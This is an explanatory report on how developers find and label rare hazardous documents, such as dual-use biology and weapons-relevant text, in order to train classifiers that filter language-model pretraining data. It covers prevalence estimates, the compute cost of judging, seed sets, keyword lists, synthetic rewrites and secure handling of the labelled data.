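# Finding rare hazardous documents to label: active learning and targeted sampling for training pretraining-data filters

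## Why a random sample contains almost no hazardous documents

Pretraining-data filtering removes selected documents from the text a language model will be trained on. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next word across hundreds of millions of web pages, so it will know little about a subject missing from those pages. Some developers use filtering to keep out knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They could instead let the model learn the material and then train it to refuse questions about it, but this gives weak protection when anyone can download the model and retrain it.

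The evidence that filtering does better is decent but mixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on web text stripped of dual-use biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards withstood. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found filtering less durable in models of protein sequences, where about $80 of computing time restored the lost performance even in the largest models. In both studies the filter could remove only what it recognised, and building a filter that recognises hazardous documents requires examples of them, which are hard to find.

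### A costly judge and a cheap filter

A developer takes a model's training data from a crawl, a large collection of web documents. The example here is a crawl of 400 million documents, about the size of the one that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. Somebody first writes a definition of what counts as hazardous. Documents that meet the definition are positives, and all others are negatives. A judge, either an expert or a large language model, reads each document it is given and decides whether it meets the definition.

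A judge costs too much to run on the whole crawl, so the developer has it label a small set of documents and trains a filter classifier on those labels. The classifier is a small model that scores every document in the crawl, and the developer removes the documents that score above some threshold. The classifier learns from the judge only through the labelled set, so if a certain kind of hazardous document is missing from that set, the classifier may well let that kind through.

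A filter's precision is the share of flagged documents that are positive, and its recall is the share of positives that it flags. If the crawl holds 4 million positives and the filter flags 5 million documents, 3 million of them positive, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. Recall usually matters more for a safety filter, because a missed page leaves hazardous material in the training data, while a wrongly removed page only deprives the model of a little general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. Their least selective filter removed 8.42% of the crawl, and the model's average score on general-knowledge tests fell by about half a percentage point.

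Anthropic's researchers divided the work in the same way. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared a large prompted model, used as a judge, with a much smaller classifier fine-tuned on labelled data. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96, and the small classifier's was 0.94. The small classifier scanned the whole corpus because the judge was too expensive to run on all of it.

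Those scores should be read with some caution, because the team had no labelled documents to test on and used language models to write both the harmful and the harmless examples. When the researchers added the judge as a second check on the real corpus, the resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly better than one trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, or that a prompt cannot capture the definition well enough. Either way, good results on synthetic documents are weak evidence of how well the judge works on the crawl, so a developer should want labels on documents from the crawl itself.

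### What 75,000 random labels buy

The obvious way to get such labels is to draw documents at random and give them to the judge. The yield depends on prevalence, the share of documents in a collection that are positive. We can imagine a broad target, dual-use science, with 1 positive in 100 documents, and a narrow target, directly weapons-relevant text, with 1 in 100,000. The crawl would then contain 4 million positives for the broad target and 4,000 for the narrow one.

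If the prevalence is *p* and the judge labels *n* random documents, the expected number of positives is *n* × *p*. Each draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding none at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. (Strictly, this treats the draws as independent, which is close enough in a crawl this large.)

With 75,000 labels, roughly the number O'Brien and colleagues collected from their judge, the broad target yields about 750 positives, and 95% of such samples would contain between about 700 and 800. The narrow target yields 0.75 positives on average. About 47% of samples (0.99999^75,000) would contain none, and another 35% would contain exactly one.

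| Random documents labelled | Broad target: expected positives | Narrow target: expected positives | Narrow target: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 75,000 | 750 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 30,000 | 30 | practically zero |
| 75,000,000 | 750,000 | 750 | practically zero |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding at least one positive takes about 3/*p* random labels. For the narrow target, that is 300,000 labels for what may be a single example. Getting 750 narrow positives, a number the broad target yields with almost no extra effort, would take 75 million random labels, nearly a fifth of the crawl.

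The judge's mistakes make this worse. Suppose it wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless documents as hazardous, which would be fairly accurate. A random sample of 75,000 documents would then produce about 75 false positives. For the broad target, the sample also contains 750 real positives, so a classifier can probably tolerate the errors. For the narrow target, it contains one real positive or none, so a classifier would mostly learn the judge's errors.

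The pool is the set of unlabelled documents from which a team chooses the next ones to label. The team can find more positives by restricting the pool to a subset of the crawl where they are more common. Enrichment is how many times more common positives are in that subset than in the whole crawl. With an enrichment of 1,000, the same 75,000 labels would yield 750 narrow positives. A subset of 400,000 documents that contained all 4,000 positives would have this enrichment.

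O'Brien and colleagues had their judge read only documents containing terms from a keyword list, and it labelled 8,538 of 74,865 as positive. That is 11.4%, compared with roughly 1% in the crawl as a whole, so the enrichment was about twelvefold at best. This meaningfully reduces the labelling needed for a broad target, but for the narrow target the same enrichment would raise the expected number of positives only from 0.75 to nine.

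### The cost of judging the whole crawl

Because positives are so rare, a developer might consider having the judge read every document. Human experts could not read them all, since at one minute each, 400 million documents would take 6.7 million hours, or more than 3,000 years of one person's full-time work.

O'Brien and colleagues published figures that allow an estimate of how much computation a language model uses to judge documents. They counted their project's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip carries out. One row of the count, "Llama 3.3 70B Distillation", comes to 4.45 × 10^19 FLOPs. They do not say what the row covers, but it is very likely the labelling, because Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, was their judge, and its other big job, writing synthetic documents, has its own row. The size of the figure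 also fits. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) it reads, so 4.45 × 10^19 FLOPs is enough to read about 318 million tokens. That is about 4,200 tokens per judged document, a plausible length for web pages heavy in scientific vocabulary.

On that reading, each judgement took about 5.9 × 10^14 FLOPs, so judging all 409,935,485 documents in the team's crawl would have taken 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs. That is about 7.8 times the 3.14 × 10^22 FLOPs used for the complete training run of one model.

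That figure is probably too high, because the judged documents were longer than most. The crawl has about 500 billion tokens, or 1,200 per document. Scaling by tokens lowers the estimate for judging to about 2.2 times the compute of the training run. The ratio also depends on the sizes of the two models, and here the judge has 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the trained model. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if the two models had been the same size, one pass of judging would have taken about a third as much compute as training.

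A third of a training run is still a lot of computation to use on a filter. The team's whole pipeline, including labeling, took 0.83% of the training computation. Running their small classifier on every document, instead of only those with keyword hits, would have taken perhaps 2.6%. For the narrow target, labeling the 75 million random documents needed to find 750 positives would have taken between 0.4 and 1.4 times the computation of the training run, depending on whether the estimate is scaled by tokens or by documents.

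### Prevalence depends on what counts as hazardous

The same data provides some support for the broad target's figure of 1 in 100. The keyword list selected 8.42% of the crawl, and of the selected documents that the judge read, it labeled 11.4% positive. If these documents were typical of the selection, about 0.96% of the crawl was positive. The filter removed a similar share, 0.94%, with the classifier's threshold set at 0.5. This match adds only limited support because the classifier learned partly from the same judge's labels, and both figures leave out any positive documents that lacked the keywords.

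The apparent amount of hazardous text also depends on the collection. For the last stage of training, the team used a smaller mixture with many more academic papers, and the same filter at the same threshold removed 2.02% of it. Lowering the threshold to a far more cautious 0.0105 removed about 5%, so the apparent amount of hazardous text more than doubled with the same classifier.

The narrow target's rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, with no comparable measurement to support it. The narrow definition covers only text of direct use for a weapon and excludes the much larger body of ordinary science around it. The true rate for a real definition could easily be several times higher or lower.

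A study of extremist speech, another kind of harmful text, gives an idea of how much estimates vary with the definition and the model applying it. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had four language models search 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open training corpus, for extremist speech under three published definitions. The strictest combination of model and definition flagged 195 documents (0.10%) and the loosest 1,356 (0.68%). Much of that sevenfold difference came from the choice of model. Under the UK government's definition alone, the models' counts ranged from 195 to 587.

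A second model then rechecked the flagged documents, which narrowed the range to 150 to 286. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 documents that had survived both checks and classed only 10 as extremist. Six others were hate speech without extremist narratives, and four were news reports. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of what language models flag for rare and subtle categories doesn't belong in them. The same 200,000 documents would contain, on average, two positives for the narrow target. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not try to estimate how much extremist text their models had missed, because a further random sample would contain too little of it.

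*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Microsoft, used a language model to classify 3 million pages, a million from each of three web corpora. It separated text that promotes or enables harm ("toxic") from text that only discusses it ("topical"). Toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the corpora and topical pages 3.4% to 10.6%. In FineWeb, a corpus already filtered for quality, 3.9% of pages were toxic, and counting topical pages too would raise that to 14.5%. The categories were hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. Weapons had no category of their own, so the study doesn't measure how common the narrow target is, but it does show that random sampling works well when the target makes up a few per cent of the web.

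### Who uses such filters, and what they disclose

Filters of this kind are also used outside research. In the August 2025 model card for its open-weight *gpt-oss* models, OpenAI reported that it had filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. It added in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) that it had cut several biology-related datasets by about half. OpenAI did not say in either description where the labels for those filters came from.

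Maiwald and colleagues call pretraining filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The public therefore has some interest in the quality of the filters and of the labels used to train them.

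The published accounts give little detail by comparison. Chen and colleagues describe six ways of classifying documents but do not report how they gathered the training labels for the one they chose, or what share of the corpus it removed. O'Brien and colleagues give by far the fullest account, which covers the number of labels, their sources, the judge and the code. Researchers outside those two projects have mostly neglected data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and copyright concerns. The companies may have worked out labelling methods in private, but outsiders have to rely on a few papers and on older work on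 rare categories in other fields.

### More positives or a better classifier

A team's reason for looking for positives affects which documents it should label. It may want to find as many positives as possible, either to remove them directly or to learn what the crawl contains. Or it may want the labels that will train the best filter classifier.

Early on, finding more positives and improving the classifier amount to the same goal, because a classifier trained on five positives needs more positives above all. Later, the two goals call for labeling different documents. Suppose a team has 50 narrow positives and can label 1,000 more documents. If it labels those most similar to the 50, it will probably find many positives, but a good part of them will be reposts and close variants. The classifier would have scored most of them highly anyway, so it improves little. If the team instead labels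 the documents the classifier is least certain about, many will turn out to be hard negatives, which are harmless documents that resemble a positive, such as a public-health page about a pathogen. This adds few positives, but the classifier gets better at telling hazardous documents from harmless ones that resemble them.

Ordinary negatives are much less useful for training. Mendu and colleagues kept only 258,000 of their 3 million judged pages for training and testing, mainly by discarding safe ones. A random sample for the narrow target consists almost entirely of such safe pages. It gives the team no positives to compare other documents with, and no classifier accurate enough for its uncertainty to show which documents to label next, so the team has to find its first examples another way.

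## Getting the first positive examples

The search for hazardous documents starts from a seed set, the first documents labelled positive. Documents found later tend to resemble these, so a bad seed set hurts the rest of the search. A team is most likely to end up with one if it starts collecting before anyone has written down what counts as hazardous.

### Writing the definition

The thousandfold difference in prevalence between the broad and narrow targets comes entirely from how they are defined. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) involved a similar choice. It uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it distinguishes three levels of knowledge: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge close to something dangerous, and the dangerous material itself. Its questions test the middle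 level because public questions about the dangerous material could have helped attackers. The broad target corresponds roughly to the middle level and the narrow target to the dangerous material.

Levels like these are too vague for a judge to apply to a web page. A usable definition also needs an inclusion rule, some exclusions and decisions about borderline cases. Li and colleagues wrote such a rule for collecting cybersecurity text. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10, and the team kept only those rated 9 or higher. To qualify, a passage had to contain enough technical detail for a reader to act on it. Textbooks, licences and resource lists on the same subject didn't qualify if they lacked that detail.

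It takes more work to decide borderline cases, such as a news report that repeats one hazardous detail, an abstract that reports a dangerous result without the method, or a 50-page document with one hazardous paragraph. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), a study of how experts judge commercial documents, recommends breaking a definition into yes/no questions, and its experts settled on nine. They also agreed to answer yes only when a sentence made the point explicitly, because they had kept reading their own assumptions into the text. Specialists judging hazardous pages would probably make the same mistake, since they can fill in steps that a page leaves out.

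If the judge grades each document on a scale of tiers instead of answering yes or no, the team can later move the boundary between positive and negative without paying for new labels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers for biological data, ordered by what an AI model could be expected to learn from each. The lowest tier covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. The tiers are designed for laboratory data, so a team filtering web pages couldn't use them unchanged.

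The team should settle the definition before it starts sampling. Otherwise the classifier learns from labels that contradict each other, and a change in the measured prevalence may reflect only a change in the definition. Correcting the definition late means relabelling, which for 75,000 documents takes as much work as the original labelling.

People revise their labelling criteria once they see real examples. In *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labelled biomedical papers, annotators at first did not label "brain" as an anatomical location but later decided that they should. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar changes among people who wrote criteria for judging a language model's answers both before and after reading some. It raises the possibility that some of these changes are just reactions to the particular answers people saw.

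In a pilot, several judges label perhaps two hundred documents, discuss their disagreements, and revise the labeling rules. They then freeze the rules and relabel the same documents. A random sample would contain hardly any positives, so someone has to pick documents that look hazardous, along with harmless ones that resemble them.

### Collections that experts have already made

The easiest positive examples to get are those that someone else has already labelled. Alongside their benchmark, Li and colleagues assembled two collections of biology papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for experiments in making a trained model forget hazardous knowledge. The "forget" set holds 24,453 papers, including those from which experts wrote the benchmark's biology questions. The "retain" set holds 66,360 papers from across general biology. The team excluded the forget papers from this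 set and used keywords to filter out other papers on the hazardous topics.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter on these two sets, which gave them thousands of expert-chosen positives before they had labelled anything. It would be hard to find a better start for a broad target in biology, but the sets still have weaknesses as training data.

The forget set contains about 16 papers for every biology question, and Li and colleagues don't say which paper led to which question. A paper's presence in the set is therefore weaker evidence that it is hazardous than an expert's reading of it against a definition. The keyword exclusion removes many of the harmless papers that share vocabulary with the hazardous ones, so a classifier could separate the two sets fairly well by vocabulary alone and then do badly on hard negatives in the crawl.

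Even a large expert collection can also miss much of the knowledge it is meant to represent. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, checked whether any long keyword from each correct answer in the benchmark appeared in the matching forget collection. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences.

The forget set helps much less for the narrow target. It consists of published research at the middle level of hazard, so most of its papers would be negatives under the narrow definition. They would be useful hard negatives, but the team would still have to find positives elsewhere.

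### Searching on purpose

People can also look for positives using a search engine and their knowledge of the subject. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, compared this with active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what to label next. They worked for a company that kept advertisements off web pages with objectionable content, such as hate speech and adult material. Depending on the category, between 1 page in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million was positive, a range that includes the rate for the narrow target.

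Their experiments used six collections in which positives were much more common:

- 35,000 web pages labelled for adult content, with about 20 negatives per positive
- 55,000 pages labelled for guns and other weapons, with about 150
- three sets of 100,000 to 130,000 pages from a web directory, with science (200), news (100) or games (100) as the positive category
- a set of newsgroup posts, with science as the positive category (about 80)

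In each experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a growing set of labelled pages and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive above a random negative (0.5 is no better than guessing). They compared random sampling with two kinds of active learning. Uncertainty sampling picks the pages the classifier is least sure about. The other method has several classifiers vote and picks pages on which they disagree, favouring likely positives. Every page already had a label, so the researchers could simulate a search by randomly drawing equal numbers of known positives and known negatives.

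The simulated search did much better than the other methods. On the newsgroup posts, it reached an AUC in the high 0.90s with considerably fewer examples than any of them. Uncertainty sampling did well there at first, then stalled for long stretches because it kept skipping groups of positives that the classifier misclassified as negative with high confidence. The voting method mostly stalled in the same way.

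The advantage of search grew as positives became rarer. Attenberg and Provost deleted positives from the science pages to create ratios from 5 negatives per positive up to 10,000. At the highest ratio, neither random nor uncertainty sampling reliably found a single positive in 10,000 draws, and the resulting classifiers ranked pages worse than guessing. Search's performance also fell, partly because the deletions left so few positives to find. This would be less of a problem in a real crawl, where even the narrow target has 4,000 positives.

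Finding an example by search usually costs more than labelling one. The researchers varied the price of a found example from half a label to 16 labels. On the newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling gave about the same improvement for the money when a found example cost as much as 8 labels. Roughly 1 in 80 of those posts was positive, and the break-even price would very likely be much higher for a rarer target. In the company's practice, paid crowd workers found several hundred positives at about twice the cost of labelling the same number of pages, though searching took longer.

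The two methods also work well in sequence. Attenberg and Provost tried a hybrid that starts with search and switches to uncertainty sampling when the accuracy gained per unit of effort falls below a set threshold. On the newsgroup posts, with search counted as 8 labels of effort, the hybrid switched after the equivalent of about 2,000 labels, and the AUC then rose sharply. It reached the high 0.9s with far less effort than either method alone. A team with no positives would do well to use the same order, although the right time to switch will vary by target.

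Attenberg and Provost also suggest that when positives are extremely rare, a team can save money by assuming that any random document is negative instead of labelling it. The resulting error is negligible for the narrow target. For the broad target, about 1 in 100 of the assumed negatives would actually be positive, which may be too many to ignore.

The study's main weakness is that it simulated search by drawing positives at random, which represents every kind of positive in proportion. No search engine does that. Attenberg and Provost say the bias could go either way, because a real search might return unusually informative examples first or might never reach some kinds at all. They also assumed that every example costs the same to find, though the hundredth probably costs more than the tenth. The experiments are therefore convincing evidence that a balanced, representative set of positives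 helps a lot, but weaker evidence that a person with a search engine would produce one.

### When a language model does the searching

In 2009 people had to do the searching, but a language-model agent can now write queries, read the results and try again. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report using one to find seed examples.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages for every positive it finds, and reading a page costs as much as one label. Random sampling needs about 100,000 labels per positive for the narrow target and 100 for the broad one, so the agent would cost about a hundredth as much as random sampling for the narrow target and 10 times as much for the broad one. This comparison ignores how useful the positives are, but it suggests that agents make most sense where positives are rarest.

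Searching with an agent doesn't remove the bias that Attenberg and Provost worried about, and may make it worse. Ten runs of the same model may share nearly the same idea of what a hazardous document looks like, while ten people's ideas would vary somewhat more. If that model also serves as the judge, it may wrongly reject unusual positives that it wouldn't have thought to look for. Attenberg and Provost wanted tools that would steer human searchers away from cases the classifier already recognised. Agents are easier to steer this way, because a team can give each run a different topic, format or language and tell it to ignore anything similar to what earlier runs found.

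The agent can search a private index of the crawl instead of the live web. Pages on the live web may not be in the crawl, while every document the agent finds in the index is one the filter will have to catch. With a private index, the team also avoids revealing what it is looking for to the company that runs a commercial search engine.

### Synthetic documents and rewrites

A team can also have a language model write positives, which gives it control over coverage. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) used GPT-4 to write 33,100 samples because some of its 51 subcategories had too few real documents. It also used GPT-4 to write 6,400 deliberately difficult samples. Of these, 3,000 were dangerous but seemed harmless, 2,500 were harmless but seemed dangerous, and the other 900 were borderline.

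*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for prompts sent to chatbots, divided its written policy into 2,940 subcategories and generated examples for each. For every harmful subcategory, it also generated a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that a classifier could not tell the two apart by vocabulary alone. Writing such pairs for web documents would be harder, because the difference often lies in technical detail that only an expert would notice.

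Critics of synthetic text usually say it is too clean. The HaloGuard developers acknowledge that generated prompts tend to be uniform in style, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it is, and they imitated the style of real prompts to reduce this effect. Anthropic saw the same effect with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On hundreds of synthetic test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. According to Anthropic, it still worked well on real conversations, but it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East.

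Many models will also refuse to write such text. *Baszta* (2026), which built a Polish safety classifier, requested one category of harmful example from a commercial model, but the model's content filter blocked about 90% of the requests. The paper instead combined words from templates, which is a poor substitute for a web page. A model that complies may produce something too vague to meet the definition, so the judge has to label synthetic documents like any others. For the narrow target, a good reason not to make such requests is that a successful one creates new weapons-relevant text.

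Rewriting avoids some of these problems because the content comes from a real document. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned that their expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, while the same knowledge could appear in the crawl as lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They had a small language model rewrite each hazardous paper, and a sample of the harmless ones, as a lecture, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't score well in testing by recognising papers it had already seen in another form.

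The rewrites ended up as the largest group of positives in the filter's training data:

| Where the training documents came from | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labelled collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites of those documents | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Crawl documents labelled by the judge | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Only about a tenth of the positives came from the crawl. The rewrites changed the format of the papers but added no new topics, so 45,801 rewrites carry much less information than 45,801 separate documents would.

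A rewrite can also lose the detail that made the original hazardous. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that after a language model rewrote 200 harmful forum posts, an automatic moderation tool still rated 184 of the rewrites harmful. If O'Brien and colleagues' rewrites also lost the hazardous detail 8% of the time, about 3,700 labels would be wrong. The rate may be quite different for long technical papers, but it would be sensible to have the judge relabel at least a sample of the rewrites.

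### Why variety matters more than number

Suppose the positives in a crawl fall into 20 equally common kinds, each a combination of topic, format and source. If a team draws 40 seeds at random from all the positives, it will miss between two and three kinds on average (20 × 0.95^40 ≈ 2.6). If it instead collects 400 seeds from a source that contains only 5 of the kinds, it will miss the other 15, and collecting more from that source won't help. In a real crawl some kinds are rarer and so harder to find, but the smaller, broader sample still covers more kinds.

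Varying the topic, document type and source website of the seeds helps prevent three different errors. If all seeds concern one topic, the classifier is unlikely to flag hazardous documents on another. If all are journal papers, it may learn to treat academic prose as a sign of hazard and miss the same content on a forum. If most come from one website, it can learn to flag pages because they contain that site's menus and footers.

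The negatives need variety too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a harm classifier over a web corpus and rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had rated most severe. The recheck confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical mistakes were domain-registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets, the standard forms that list a chemical's risks. These mistakes likely occurred because the classifier's training data had too few harmless pages of these types.

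A team can track variety with a grid of topics against formats, recording how many seeds are in each cell and how many separate websites they come from, and counting near-copies once. The empty cells show where to search next, or which documents to rewrite. With a fixed budget, finding the first seed for an empty cell is usually more useful than adding a tenth to a cell that already has nine.

### Handling the collection safely

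The 4,000 narrow positives in the crawl are hard to find among 400 million other documents. A labelled set removes this difficulty, because it gathers the worst documents in one place and confirms that each one is hazardous. A file of document addresses with their classifier scores does the same. A team should decide who may see such files before creating them.

Existing projects have mostly restricted access to their data or withheld it. Researchers who want the WMDP biology forget set must fill in a form run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They must give their affiliations, name every collaborator who may see the papers, and agree not to share the set without permission. Maiwald and colleagues released neither the data they filtered out nor their model weights.

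Li and colleagues were stricter with their questions than with the papers. Experts flagged any question they thought sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export controls. The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from publication and used them as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which suggests that a team can do some of its work on milder material and leave the most sensitive material unpublished.

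For more dangerous data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where approved users bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. They also suggest hardware keys, limits on bulk downloads and logs of who opened what. In a labelling project, judges could read documents on a locked-down system and export only document numbers and labels. If the judge is a language model, the team should run it on its own machines, because a call to an outside service sends the hazardous text to another company.

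Human labellers also need written rules against copying text into other tools, looking up the missing parts of a procedure, or discussing specific documents outside the project. They need to know whom to tell if they find something much worse than the definition covers. The definition can be sensitive too, since a precise description of the most dangerous text partly explains what makes it dangerous. The nuclear agency therefore wrote its list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic. A team working on the narrow target could similarly write a full definition for a few cleared experts and a less specific one for everyone else. Labellers using the less specific version will make more errors, so the experts should recheck every document those labellers mark as positive.

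## Building a keyword list and sampling from its hits

Once a team has a seed set, the least compute-intensive way to find more positives is to search the crawl for words that appear in the seeds. Matching words requires no language model or GPUs, so a team can check every page and give the judge a sample of the pages that match (the hits). O'Brien and colleagues did this for dual-use biology and published enough counts for readers to check some of their figures.

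### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

Llama 3.3 70B, which also served as the judge, first read 15,231 of the expert-chosen hazardous papers and listed the specialised terms in each. Its instructions were to list names, methods and abbreviations that would be rare outside scientific writing, and to exclude everyday words, words common to many sciences, and words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made widely familiar.

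A hazardous paper also contains plenty of harmless technical vocabulary, so the team ran a second pass. The same model classified each term, without the paper it came from, as relevant to biological risk or not. This is a sensible test because string matching also ignores context.

In the third step, the team calculated a "pos-ratio" for each term by comparing how often it appeared in hazardous papers and in general biology papers. Their formula is a little unclear, but they state that hazardous papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences of every term they kept. They chose the 0.4 cut-off by trying different values on a separate validation set. The final list had 6,178 terms.

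How strict a cut-off of 0.4 is depends on the mix of papers. The harmless papers outnumbered the hazardous ones by between three and four to one, so a term equally common in both would have a pos-ratio of about 0.2. To reach 0.4, it had to be between two and three times as common in the hazardous papers. *Something to Talk About* (2026), a study of social-media posts about ransomware attacks on hospitals, kept only keywords with a precision above 0.75. It measured precision on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant posts, so a keyword had to be more than three times as common in the relevant ones. The two cut-offs are therefore quite close, and a team that borrows either number should first adjust it to the mix in its own sample.

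The last step is a counting rule. A document with two or more listed terms goes on to the filter classifier, and every other document stays in the training data without further checks. (One sentence in the paper puts the limit at "more than two", but the blog post by O'Brien and colleagues confirms two or more.)

### What the list caught

The rule selected 8.42% of the crawl, or about 34.5 million documents. The judge labelled 74,865 of these, about 1 in 460. The judge's prompt was to label borderline documents positive and to lean towards positive for technical text about COVID-19, so its count of positives is probably too high.

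Most of the labelled hits (59,536) went into the classifier's training data, and the rest went into the validation and test sets. The hits made up 30% of the 198,184 training documents. About a third of all the training documents were positive.

Across all three sets, 8,538 of the judged hits (11.4%) were positive. Multiplying 11.4% by the 8.42% of the crawl that matched the list gives the earlier estimate that 0.96% of the crawl, or about 3.9 million documents, is positive. This estimate counts only positives that the list can find, and it assumes that the judged hits were drawn at random from all 34.5 million hits. Sampling error alone would put it between 0.94% and 0.98%.

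The count may also be missing some positives. In the validation and test sets, 13.4% of the hits are positive, compared with 10.9% in the training set, a gap that is almost certainly too large to be chance. The validation and test sets each contain 2,444 hazardous papers, a tenth of the 24,453 in the original collection. That should leave about 19,560 for the training set, but it has only 15,231. Its rewritten positives and positive hits are also about a fifth lower than expected. The team seems to have dropped about a fifth of the training positives without mentioning it, perhaps because they were near-copies. If so, 13.4% is the better figure, and the positives that the list can find make up about 1.1% of the crawl, though the difference hardly matters for planning.

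The classifier removed 0.94% of the crawl at a threshold of 0.5, but this doesn't independently confirm the estimate because the classifier learned from the same judge's labels. If the judge had wrongly labeled many harmless pages as positive, both the estimate and the share removed would have risen. Checking the estimate independently would require expert labels on a random sample of hits and a sample of unflagged pages.

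The 0.94% is also not all the text that matters. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model card for the project's models, gives the test scores for each version of the filter:

| Filter | Share of crawl removed | Share of last-stage data removed | Hazardous-biology score | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 33.7% | 55.8% |
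| List, then classifier at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List alone | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the hazardous questions. The filter at 0.5 lowered the score about 60% as much as the list alone did, while removing a ninth as much of the crawl. The model must have learned something about the subject from the hits that scored below 0.5. Perhaps the classifier missed some positives, or pages that are harmless individually are informative together. Each row describes a single trained model, so the gap between 30.5% and 29.9% could easily be noise.

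### One list, three precisions

O'Brien and colleagues report a precision of 58% for their list on papers and rewrites, and 44% once they add web pages to the test set. On hits from the crawl, the judge's labels imply about 11%. The list is the same in all three cases, but the documents differ:

| Test documents | Positives among all documents | Precision of the list | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
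| Papers and rewrites | 43% | 58% | 1.35 |
| The same, plus judged web pages | 36% | 44% | 1.24 |
| The crawl | about 1% | about 11% | about 12 |

Precision depends on the list's recall *r*, the prevalence *p*, and the share of harmless documents that the list wrongly flags, *f*:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Both *p* and *f* are lower in the crawl than among the papers and rewrites. Prevalence falls from 43% to about 1%, which greatly lowers precision, but the fall in *f* partly offsets this. The list flagged about 6,860 of 12,884 harmless documents (53%) among the papers and rewrites, because most of them were about biology and used much of the same vocabulary. It flagged only about 7.5% of harmless pages in the crawl. If it had flagged 53% there too, precision would have been below 2%.

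A developer who used the 58% precision to plan a labelling budget would budget for far too few labels. At that precision, finding 8,538 positives would take about 14,650 labels, but O'Brien and colleagues needed 74,865. Only precision measured on hits from the crawl itself is useful for planning, and a few hundred labels are enough for a first estimate if the target is broad.

### The reported recall of 98%

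The team also reports that the list catches 98% of positives, but the test documents make it hard to know whether this would hold for the web.

The first group of test positives consists of 2,444 papers and 7,338 rewrites of them. The papers come from the same expert collection as those that supplied the terms, so the keyword list was almost bound to match them. According to the paper's main text, the team extracted terms from all 24,453 papers, which would include the test papers, but the more detailed appendix limits this to the 15,231 in the training set. The rewrites add little, because the prompts for two of the three formats required the model to keep all technical terminology.

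The second group consists of 7,664 web pages that the judge had labelled, 1,027 of them positive. The team had taken all of these pages from the list's hits, so the list could not miss any. The published percentages confirm this. Adding the web pages to the test raises the number of correctly flagged documents by about 1,027 and the number of wrongly flagged ones by about 6,636, out of 6,637 harmless pages. Overall recall rises from 98.02% to 98.21% only because the list was certain to flag the added positives.

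The 98% is therefore a fair estimate for scientific papers on the collection's subjects, but it is not evidence about forum posts that explain the same things in plain words, or lectures with misspelled names. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would be hard.

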